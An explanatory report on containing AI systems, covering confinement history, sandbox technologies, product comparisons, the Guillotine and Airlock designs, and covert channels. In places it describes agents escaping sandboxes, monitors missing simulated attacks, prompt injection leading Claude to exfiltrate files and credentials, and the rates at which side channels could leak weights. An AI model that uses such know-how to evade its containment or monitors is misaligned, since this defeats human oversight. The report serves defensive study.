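# Containing advanced AI: isolation, human control, and a required share of research for safety

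## What containment is, and how it came to be paired with a safety spending rule

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using controls outside the system to limit what it can reach and affect. For example, a company can contain an AI program by running it on a computer with no network connection, or by letting it read only one folder of files. A well-built limit holds whatever the program attempts.

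Computer scientists have studied containment since the early 1970s, long before any AI system needed containing. It matters more now because companies let AI systems run commands, install software and work for hours with little supervision. In policy debate, containment has also been paired with a proposal to legally require leading AI companies to devote a minimum share of their research to safety, about 20 percent in the best-known version. The two ideas appear together in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher.

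### Models, agents and what they need to reach

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces an output, such as an answer or computer code. The output depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the function. Developers set the weights through a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips that automatically adjusts them little by little until the outputs score better on some measure.

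When training ends, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A copy on somebody else's machine is outside every barrier the developer has built. In a 2023 interview with Suleyman by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast covers AI risk, the host Rob Wiblin said that a company that publishes a model's weights has more or less given up control over the model. Suleyman doubted that outsiders could remove a published model's safety training as easily as Wiblin had suggested, but he too wanted restrictions on publishing more powerful future models.

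A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model joined to software that acts on that output. The software runs a command the model has written and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command, until the job is done or someone stops it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are lists of questions. Others give an agent a realistic task in an artificial setting. Developers often run these tests before they know how a new model behaves, so containment is most needed there.

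Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an accounting program. To run the program, the agent needs a package of ready-made code that is missing from the machine. It has to download the package from a public collection on the internet and install it, which runs code that strangers wrote. The agent cannot do its job without a network connection, but an unrestricted connection would also let it send the company's accounts anywhere or connect to another firm's server.

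Containing this agent means finding an arrangement between those extremes. The company might run it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits a program's access to files, networks and other programs. The sandbox could allow a connection to a single outside machine, which holds packages the company has already checked. The agent could then install only the packages that someone had anticipated it would need.

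### Alignment, security and monitoring

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. An aligned coding agent with an open internet connection would download the package it needs and connect to nothing else. Containment would block all other connections, whether or not the agent was aligned.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, base their definition on this difference. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks. They argue that an unsafe one would have reasons to falsify tests, take more computing resources, hide copies of itself in a machine's built-in software and break into computers on the internet. They define containment as the barriers that prevent these actions, and treat "boxing" and "confinement" as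 synonyms. They contrast these barriers with two properties that developers might build into the system itself. One is value learning, in which the system learns what people value and furthers it, and the other is corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, interruption and shutdown. A system with both would not need containment, but they argue for it anyway because developers rarely get such complicated software right on the first try.

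Ordinary computer security is mostly about keeping intruders out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) observed that designers of protection systems usually worry about unauthorised access to data, whereas he was concerned with a program that the user had deliberately let in. A thief who breaks into a company's network to copy a model's weights is an ordinary security problem, while a coding agent that uploads the accounts it was given to work on is a containment problem. The two can overlap. A booby-trapped package could take over the agent from outside, and the same sandbox would then have to limit the damage from both kinds of problem.

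Containment also requires more than disconnecting a computer from the network. Babcock and colleagues considered disconnection because it is possible in the laboratory tests they had in mind. They objected that an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world, does not protect the test results, the monitoring equipment or the hardware from the system under test. If the coding agent edits the file that records whether its repair worked, it has affected something it should not have, even though no data has left the building.

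Finally, monitoring means watching what a system does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the automated monitoring that Anthropic, which develops Claude, set out in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested it on 40 simulated attacks, with ten monitoring trials. Half of the attacks escaped it in every trial, and it caught only 8 of the 40 every time. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

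A monitor that can stall an action is a kind of barrier, so the line between monitoring and containment is not perfectly sharp. But a monitor has to identify which actions are bad, and in those trials it often failed to. Blocking a connection requires no such judgment, which is the method's strength. Its drawback is that the coding agent's upload fails even when it is an honest backup rather than a theft.

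Monitoring depends on containment in another way. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested tripwires, devices that watch an AI system and shut it down if it seems to be behaving dangerously. Babcock and colleagues point out that a system with full control over its own hardware might remove them. Barriers inside the container could keep the system from reaching the tripwires or learning what they respond to.

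### From Lampson's note to the sandboxes of today's agents

Lampson was concerned with a commercial problem. A customer runs a program supplied by someone else, which Lampson called a "service", and has to give it private data to work on. Even if the service can read only that data, it can still harm the customer in two ways. It may not perform as advertised, but then the customer has the wrong answers as evidence and can demand compensation. Or it may pass the data to its owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of the leak. Lampson called the task of constraining a program so that it cannot leak data the confinement problem.

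He required only that a solution prevent any confined program from leaking, not that a program which works when unconfined still work under confinement. He added that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not part of the program's nature. His account already contains the modern distinction between containment and alignment, although it concerned programs that nobody would have called intelligent.

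Lampson's first rule was total isolation, which meant that a confined program may not call any other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because even a routine request to the supervisor, the core software that manages the computer, can carry information out. (He sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the customer's bill, and covert channels never meant to carry information.) So he proposed a weaker rule, which he named transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the second must be either trusted by the customer or confined as well.

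Fifty years later, the rule fits the coding agent quite well. The agent calls an installer, the installer contacts a package repository, and each package may run its own code. Each of these must be inside the sandbox or be something the company has good reason to trust. A tight sandbox around the agent is of little use if the agent can use a program outside it to do what the agent is forbidden to do.

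The confinement problem became a standard part of computer security. The chapter *Confinement Problem* in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* starts with Lampson's account, then covers two methods, the sandbox and the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

Writers on advanced AI took up a similar idea, which they called the "AI box". Unlike Lampson's service, which might have a dishonest owner, the boxed system might itself try to escape, and might be cleverer than its guards. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in the 1980s that people could confine machines of superhuman ability and use their output. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI in text conversations and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let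 him out. Babcock and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that human factors make an AI hard to contain. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing such systems inside simulated worlds, and asked how to stop information leaking across the boundary.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy brought the discussion back to Lampson's field by defining AI confinement as a computer security problem. He proposed restricting what a system could communicate so that even a superintelligent one could not trick its operator into doing something dangerous. This did not address technical attacks, and as late as 2017 Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, wrote that "essentially no work" had gone into preventing such a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. They recommended combining several different kinds of existing tools so that a flaw in one would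 not compromise the whole container.

Babcock and colleagues also counted inconvenience among the main risks to their own guidelines, because a researcher might break something critical in an otherwise secure container to get around a limitation. With the coding agent, for example, if installing a package takes a programmer two days of requests, the programmer will sooner or later switch the restriction off.

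Later designs are more drastic. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard University announced a proposal by its director James Mickens, with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, for a hypervisor named Guillotine. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines, and this one would treat a powerful model as a potential rogue from the start. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) drew attention to its physical fail-safes, which include electromechanically disconnecting network cables and, at the extreme, flooding the data centre. The design rests on the argument that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement, and that more capable models may learn to evade them.

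The sandboxes around most coding agents are far more modest than the AI box and closer to what Lampson's customer needed. They have to stop careless mistakes, as well as anything worse, while still letting the agent do its work. Containment is now a legal concern too. LawAI, a legal research institute, held a joint event with a Washington policy centre on recent "AI agent containment failures". Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director of US law and policy, said the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" and called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

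### Suleyman's wider meaning, and the first of the ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar use "containment" much more broadly than Lampson's successors do. Their glossary defines it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down technologies. This definition includes monitoring and applies to a whole technology rather than a particular program. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from their book, describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. Suleyman reserves the literal "kind of magic box" for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. In this broader sense, an export ban on advanced chips is a form of containment, though it puts no barrier around any program. So is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the book counts among history's rare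 and flawed examples.

The book calls the narrower idea "technical containment". In a passage that a reader copied out on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, the term refers to what happens in a laboratory, including air gaps, sandboxes, simulations, off switches and other built-in safety measures. From here on, this report uses "containment" in this technical sense, to mean a limit on what a particular system can reach and affect.

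Suleyman preferred the wide sense because he thought the main threat was the spread of power to anyone who could obtain the technology. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he did not expect a model to get "out of the box" and deceive people into giving it more resources simply because it was developed. He accepted Wiblin's summary that misuse was the imminent danger and that models acting against human efforts to control them would be a concern in ten years and beyond. That timing looks too relaxed now that policy conferences discuss containment failures by agents, though this does not mean he was wrong about misuse.

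The book ends with ten steps toward containment in the wide sense, ranging from computer code and DNA to international treaties. The first three are technical safety, audits and choke points in the hardware supply. The next three cover the duties of developers, businesses and governments, and the last four are alliances between states, a more open culture about failure, popular movements and coherence among the other steps. The pairing of containment with a spending rule comes from the first step, technical safety, in which Suleyman includes isolated environments for testing advanced systems, an off switch, a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and a law reserving a minimum share of corporate research budgets for safety.

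In *AI's Wave*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found the Apollo comparison naive. They borrowed the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty, and argued that an international AI safety programme would be the second kind of problem even if the money were available. The objection seems to apply more to the spending rule than to the other measures in the step. Engineers can test whether a sandbox withstands attack or an off switch stops the system, but nobody can yet say how much safety work a budget share would need to fund.

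There is still a sensible connection between containment and the spending rule. Babcock and colleagues wanted containment as a place to test and develop systems with more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution, and somebody has to do and fund that research. But a company could spend a fifth of its research budget on safety while running its coding agents on open connections, or isolate all its agents without funding any research into why they need isolation.

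## How an AI system is isolated: containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

Most sandboxes for AI agents run the model's commands but do not contain the model itself. When a coding agent works on an accounting program, for example, only its commands run inside the sandbox, and the model's weights usually sit on servers elsewhere. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The training software runs on trusted servers, and the agents' commands run on other machines. The only permitted network route between them goes through a service that handles every request.

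How well a sandbox isolates the commands an AI system runs depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file or a network connection it must ask the kernel to do so, through a request known as a system call. Linux has more than 400 kinds of system call, and a flaw in the code that handles one of them can sometimes let a program take over the whole machine. Forms of isolation therefore differ mainly in how much access they give a program to the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

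### Restrictions on a single process

The lightest method runs the program directly on the host, where the kernel rejects some of its system calls. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Apple's macOS has a comparable mechanism called Seatbelt.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for agents. Rules the user can state in advance, such as a list of readable folders, go to the kernel before the program starts. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel holds the system call while a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, checks it. The supervisor can also set file changes aside until the user accepts or discards them.

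Wang and Zheng report that their sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with roughly 100 for the minimal virtual machine Firecracker and 300 for a container from Docker, a widely used container system. Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Once running, a database in their sandbox worked at full speed.

The program can still reach the host's kernel through any system call the rules allow. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel and the supervisor, and their design does not address kernel flaws. If the program can exploit such a flaw, there is no further barrier to contain it.

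The restrictions also need to sit outside the agent's own software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source assistants that run on the user's computer. All four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the part that handles the text may also be able to switch off the rules.

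### Containers and user-space kernels

A container gives a program its own files, network settings and list of running programs. From inside, it looks much like a separate computer, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that affects one affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

Containers are popular because they start quickly, use little memory and run most Linux software unchanged. DeepSeek uses them for most software-engineering tasks and can fit up to 3,200 on one machine, compared with 800 minimal virtual machines. But containers share a kernel, which Huang and colleagues consider unsuitable for some security-sensitive work.

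Another difficulty is that many software projects require an agent to start its own containers. One way to allow this from inside a container is to run the outer container in privileged mode, which removes much of the isolation. An article from Docker concludes that such an agent should have a virtual machine.

gVisor keeps the convenience of containers but puts a second kernel in between. This is a user-space kernel, meaning that it runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's special powers. It intercepts the contained program's system calls, answers most of them itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. To reach the host, an attacker would generally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw behind one of the calls that gVisor can still make.

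The extra step takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and sequential file reads that are 20 to 40 percent slower. Neither matters much for an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from its model. Programs also fail if they depend on a kernel feature that gVisor does not reproduce. gVisor's developers (2026) report that compatibility has grown significantly and that agent software falls well within what gVisor supports.

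### Virtual machines, full-sized and minimal

A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program running inside it makes system calls to that system's kernel instead of the host's. If the program takes over this inner kernel, it controls the virtual machine but not the host. To take over the host, it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates the disk, screen and network card.

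Full virtual machines can run almost anything. DeepSeek uses them for Android, for instance, and for tasks that need graphics. They take the most resources of DeepSeek's options, and they simulate many devices, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

Minimal virtual machines, or microVMs, shorten that list. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, simulates only a few devices and lets the host closely control the channels it offers to the machine inside. Docker's article cites a boot time of 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. But microVMs support a narrower range of uses. DeepSeek runs Linux software in Firecracker machines and uses full virtual machines for Android and graphics. Its Firecracker machines also use more memory and start more slowly than its containers.

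*SideKernel* (2026) argues that microVMs are stronger than containers because the contained agent never interacts directly with the host's kernel. It leaves open whether they are also stronger than Seatbelt, since that depends on the attack being considered. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that ordinary virtual machines were inadequate against a capable agent. The firm also found a minimal virtual machine harder to escape, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

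### Separate computers

An AI system on a physically separate computer shares no processor, memory or kernel with the machines it might endanger. It can use everything on its own computer, including the built-in startup software, but it can reach other machines only through the connections somebody has provided.

One unit of DeepSeek's system runs up to about 380,000 sandboxes at once on nearly 160 machines. Giving each sandbox its own hardware would take about 380,000 computers, and somebody would have to clean each one thoroughly between jobs, whereas software can delete a virtual machine. So physical separation usually makes more sense between groups of machines, as with DeepSeek's trusted servers and the machines that run its agents' commands.

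### Five sandboxes compared

The order from process restrictions to separate hardware reflects how much has to fail before a program can escape, but it does not show which product is safest. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. Arrakis, microsandbox and e2b use microVMs (Firecracker, in e2b's case), daytona uses ordinary containers, and the fifth product is gVisor.

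They took six measurements. From inside each sandbox, they tried 14 kernel features connected with past attacks and counted how many they could reach. They also made 28 attempts to read facts about the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. They worked out, largely by reading source code, which of seven standard Linux protections an operator could add, although their server did not let them check one of the seven. For the remaining three measurements, they used public records: security flaws published over two years, how quickly each product adopted fixes, and the use of fuzzing (automatically feeding a program large amounts of odd input to expose flaws).

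| Product | Isolation | Kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host facts leaked, of 28 | Protections the operator cannot add | Published flaws (of which could aid escape) | Isolation software in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | microVM | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | unchanged for 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | microVM | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0) | current |
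| gVisor | user-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | current |
| daytona | container | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | current |

How much information leaked corresponded closely to the type of isolation. Daytona's containers revealed the most because they read much of their information from the host's kernel. The number of reachable kernel features corresponded less closely, as two of the three microVM products did no better than the container. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, but the result suggests that a buyer learns little from the word "microVM" alone.

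Firecracker can make only 55 kinds of system call to the host, compared with gVisor's 84. This gives an intruder fewer places to attack, but those places may still have flaws. Both of Firecracker's published flaws could help a program cross the boundary because they were in its own components, not in the parts of the kernel that it blocks off.

Microsandbox has no published flaws, but that may only mean that few people have searched for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing of its isolation software and no academic study of it, so they treat its security as unmeasured. Of the five products, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results, though companies may well test the others in private.

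Slow updates turned out to be a large problem. Developers of the underlying isolation software nearly always had a fix ready by the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's often shipped fixes months earlier. But arrakis and self-hosted e2b had kept the same version for more than a year. Each was missing a fix for a flaw that could aid escape, while daytona, with the weakest type of isolation, had all the relevant fixes. (Outsiders could not tell which version e2b's own cloud service was running.)

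Daytona's results probably make containers look worse than they have to be. An operator cannot add five of the seven protections, four of them because Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode. The underlying container software would accept all seven. A container's dependence on the host's kernel is harder to fix. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws, compared with 11 in the isolation software of all five products combined. Some of the kernel flaws can't be reached from inside a container, but a container has no second kernel to protect the host from the rest.

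Andronchik and Lokhmakov assessed whether each product was adequate at resisting escape, hiding the host, accepting extra protections and receiving fixes, and chose not to combine the measurements into an overall score. Only gVisor passed on resisting escape without reservations, and no product passed on all four criteria. The study involved no live attacks and assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, so it is better evidence about how these products were built and maintained than about whether a capable model could escape them.

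### Why Anthropic uses three different boundaries

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three products, each isolated behind a different boundary. The company chose each boundary mostly based on where the agent had to work and whether its users could judge a risky command.

On the chat site claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, never on the user's computer. The container therefore mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps customers separate from one another. Users do not have to approve individual commands, but the container's files disappear after the session, and Claude cannot open files on the user's computer.

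Programmers who use Claude Code need an agent that works with the files and tools already on their machines. At first, the product asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and Anthropic expected users to be able to read a command and see what it would do. Users soon paid less attention to the requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox that restricts the agent's processes, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can now read files and write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. It does not have to ask permission within those limits, so requests fell by 84 percent. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a tired user can still approve a command that runs without them.

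Claude Cowork is meant for office work, and many of its users could not be expected to evaluate computer code. Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgment, so it gave the agent a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and a settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. Passwords and keys stay outside it. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. A misbehaving agent could still damage any files in that folder that it has permission to change.

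In the strict version of this design, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control software outside and kept only code execution inside. It judged that this made little difference to security. It also moved out the connectors that link the agent to other programs on the computer, and now treats them like any other software a user might install. Corporate security teams complained that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as watching live.

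Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable across the three products, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had written itself. Anthropic is describing its own products, but the admission about the filter is unflattering.

### Guillotine: separate cores and physical fail-safes

Guillotine and Airlock are designed to contain an AI system that is hostile and good at attacking computers. Unlike the sandboxes above, Guillotine encloses the model itself.

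On an ordinary processor, a virtual machine and its hypervisor take turns on the same cores, the units that carry out instructions. The hypervisor's work leaves traces in shared parts of the chip, and a program can sometimes infer secrets from them. This kind of leak is called a side channel. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes chips that avoid the sharing by having some cores run only the model and others only the hypervisor. Each group would have its own memory, with no wiring from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, could pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, cut its power, or read and change its memory. It could also prevent the model from creating new executable code.

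The model must write a request into a shared area of memory to use a disk, a network or even the graphics chips that do most of its calculations. A hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device and returns the result. The model can communicate over a network this way in normal operation, although the Berkman Klein Center describes the design as air-gapped. The hypervisor identifies itself to the computer at the other end as the host of a potentially dangerous model, and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that models cannot work together to improve themselves.

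A detector watches the model's communications and internal state. If it raises an alarm, the operators can move the model through increasingly severe levels of isolation:

1. Normal operation, with the hypervisor handling all communication.
2. Restricted inputs or outputs, or additional logging.
3. No communication, but with the power on so that the hypervisor can examine the model.
4. Power off and cables disconnected.
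5. Cables physically damaged, so that somebody has to replace them.
6. Destruction of the installation, for example by fire or flooding.

The hypervisor software can tighten the isolation level but cannot relax it. Three of the seven human administrators can also agree to tighten it, but relaxing it requires five, so a model that has won over one or two of them gains little. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system switches to the fourth level.

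Guillotine's operators must trust the chips, the hypervisor, the physical switches and the detector. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's code is correct. The detector looks weaker, because they suggest several methods for it without choosing one. A model that doesn't set off the detector keeps all the access that normal operation allows. The paper is a proposal and includes no measurements, but Guillotine could slow a model considerably, because every request to a graphics chip goes through a hypervisor core.

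### Airlock: a second machine for the agent's traffic

Many agent systems have a supervisor program that enforces the rules and keeps the logs, but an agent that breaks into the supervisor can change both. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) cites OpenAI's report of agents escaping sandboxes during training as one reason to put the supervisor somewhere safer. Its design runs the agent and the supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. The processor and its built-in software protect these machines' memory even from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

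The agent's machine has one connection for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine, the Airlock. When the agent tries to open a web page, the Airlock checks the request against the user's rules and, if they allow it, makes the connection itself. The agent has only dummy passwords, which the Airlock replaces with real ones in approved requests. The Airlock also checks access to files. An agent that takes over its own kernel still has to send all its network and file traffic through the Airlock. Records of that traffic go to an outside log that accepts additions but no changes, so earlier entries remain intact even if the Airlock is compromised.

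When Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, no commercial processor had the Arm security features it needs. They measured its speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They compared it with the same agent software running in a single confidential virtual machine:

| Measurement | Single machine | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
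| Round trip, 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Average agent task, in total | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Average agent task, local work only | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |

Bulk transfers between the agent and its supervisor ran 51 to 70 percent slower. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 percent, but a program that saved every small change to disk immediately got through 35 percent less work. The task figures come from 12 tasks, each run six times in each set-up. Local work took a third longer, but total time rose by only 7 percent because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Turning on the outside log raised the average time to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new secure web connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its record.

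These totals are rough because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run. On disk-heavy tasks, Airlock even came out 4 percent faster. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. The baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the figures exclude the overhead of using one at all. Still, the overhead of the second machine seems acceptable for an agent that mostly waits for its model.

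Airlock's security depends on the processor, the processor's built-in software and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a whole Linux kernel, but not on the host or the agent's kernel. The design does not cover physical attacks, and an agent working with a hostile host would still have some covert channels. In the tests, the model ran outside both machines, and the agent reached it through OpenAI's online service. Airlock also depends on the user to choose the right rules, and it cannot stop an agent from misusing a service those rules allow.

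## What still passes in and out of an isolated system

A sandbox with no openings would be useless, because somebody has to give the coding agent its task, the accounting program and the packages the program needs, and the agent has to return the repaired code. The forms of isolation described above let somebody control these openings, but the incoming data can still contain hidden instructions, and the agent's answers can still reveal secrets.

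### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak information: storage, legitimate and covert. Suppose a customer uses a confined program to prepare a tax return, and the program's owner wants to learn whether the customer is married.

A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can later read. For example, the program could create a temporary file only for married customers, and the owner could then check whether the file exists. Lampson thought fairly simple techniques could block these channels once someone had found them all, but that finding them was hard. In one of his examples, the program writes nothing and signals by opening and closing a file that another program is trying to use.

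The service needs a legitimate channel to work. Its owner gets a copy of each bill, so the program could reveal which customers are married by charging them a penny more. Lampson estimated that a strict bill format could limit the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. An AI agent's answer to its user is also a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more hidden information than a bill.

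A covert channel carries information through something not intended for communication, such as the load on the computer. A program could leak whether a customer is married by doing a minute of pointless arithmetic only for married customers, while another program measures how much the machine slows down. Other people's work on the machine would add noise, but Lampson noted that a suitable encoding can get a message through reliably as long as the first program has some effect on the machine's speed.

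Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the supervisor would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity until the load matched the customer's specification. This could be inefficient, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative: limiting how much a covert channel can carry. Several current proposals for protecting model weights apply the same idea to ordinary network traffic.

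### What a permitted destination allows

Companies often control an agent's egress (its outgoing traffic) with a filter that lets the agent contact only the servers on an approved list.

Anthropic learned of this method's weakness from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork. The filter had to permit connections to Anthropic's own online service because the product cannot work without it. But that service also accepts file uploads, and instructions hidden in a document could lead Claude to upload the user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

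Anthropic now thinks of each address on such a list as a grant of capability, because the agent can use every function it can reach there. A company that lets its coding agent download packages from a code-sharing site may also be letting it publish files there. Even a service that only supplies packages is an opening, as OpenAI found in 2026. Anthropic now also uses a checkpoint inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's own credential. The checkpoint has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's.

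Customers' own security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The logs that administrators collect afterwards are little help when hostile content has led an agent to send data out because, as Anthropic points out, they record only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect incoming material before the model reads it, although this causes delays and misses some attacks.

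### Why a rate limit protects weights but not passwords

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, usually measured in bits per second. The size of a file divided by the capacity is the shortest time in which the file can leave. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key can leave in just over four minutes. A terabyte of model weights, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years.

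| Capacity | 256-bit key | 1,000-character message | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours | 250,000 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | 0.3 seconds | 8 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 megabit per second | under 1 millisecond | 8 milliseconds | 3 months |
| 1 gigabit per second | under 1 microsecond | 8 microseconds | 2.2 hours |

The last column assumes that a thief has to move every bit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink its weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. At 1 megabit per second, a theft that would take three months could then take about one to six days. Most of their tests used small models, but they found signs that larger ones compress even better.

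A limit on outgoing data can still make stealing a model's weights very slow, but it does almost nothing to protect short secrets. Stretching the theft of a 256-bit key over a year would require a limit of about one bit every 34 hours, and no useful system could answer questions at that rate.

Much valuable information is short, such as a file of cloud credentials. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send such a file to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defences were to block the destination or keep the file out of the agent's reach.

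Research ideas can be just as compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A few hundred characters can also hold a command to an outside program or an answer that persuades its reader to act.

Ordinary answers can also reveal details of the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which outsiders used a model's normal public interface to work out its approximate weights or details of its design. Outsiders may also be able to train an imitation on the model's answers, though its refusals might make its dangerous abilities harder to copy. If these threats prove realistic, DeepMind would want ways to detect such attempts and limit how much each customer can ask.

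### What an air gap stops and what it leaves

A program contained behind an air gap cannot upload files or contact an outside server, and nobody can send it commands over the internet. But somebody still has to bring in software and take out results, usually on a disk or memory stick, which can also carry hidden content.

People also go in and out. The think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, points out that they cannot memorise a terabyte of weights or read it out over the telephone. They can, however, remember an idea or leave with a drive in a pocket. IAPS also warns that an attacker in the supply chain may tamper with chips, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

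Physical emissions are harder to control, because a running computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and the power it draws varies with its work. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, collects measurements of how much data these signals can carry. In one experiment, a computer's ordinary memory chips sent 300,000 bits per second by radio to a receiver beside them, or 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. In another, software sent about 1,000 bits per second along a power line by varying the processor's workload. Purpose-built equipment is much faster, and one team used it to send 17 million bits per second through a steel plate as vibrations.

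At 100,000 bits per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years, but sending out an encryption key would take less than three milliseconds. A contained program could not use these channels without outside help, because someone would need a receiver within range.

MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to work out how much protection is enough:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

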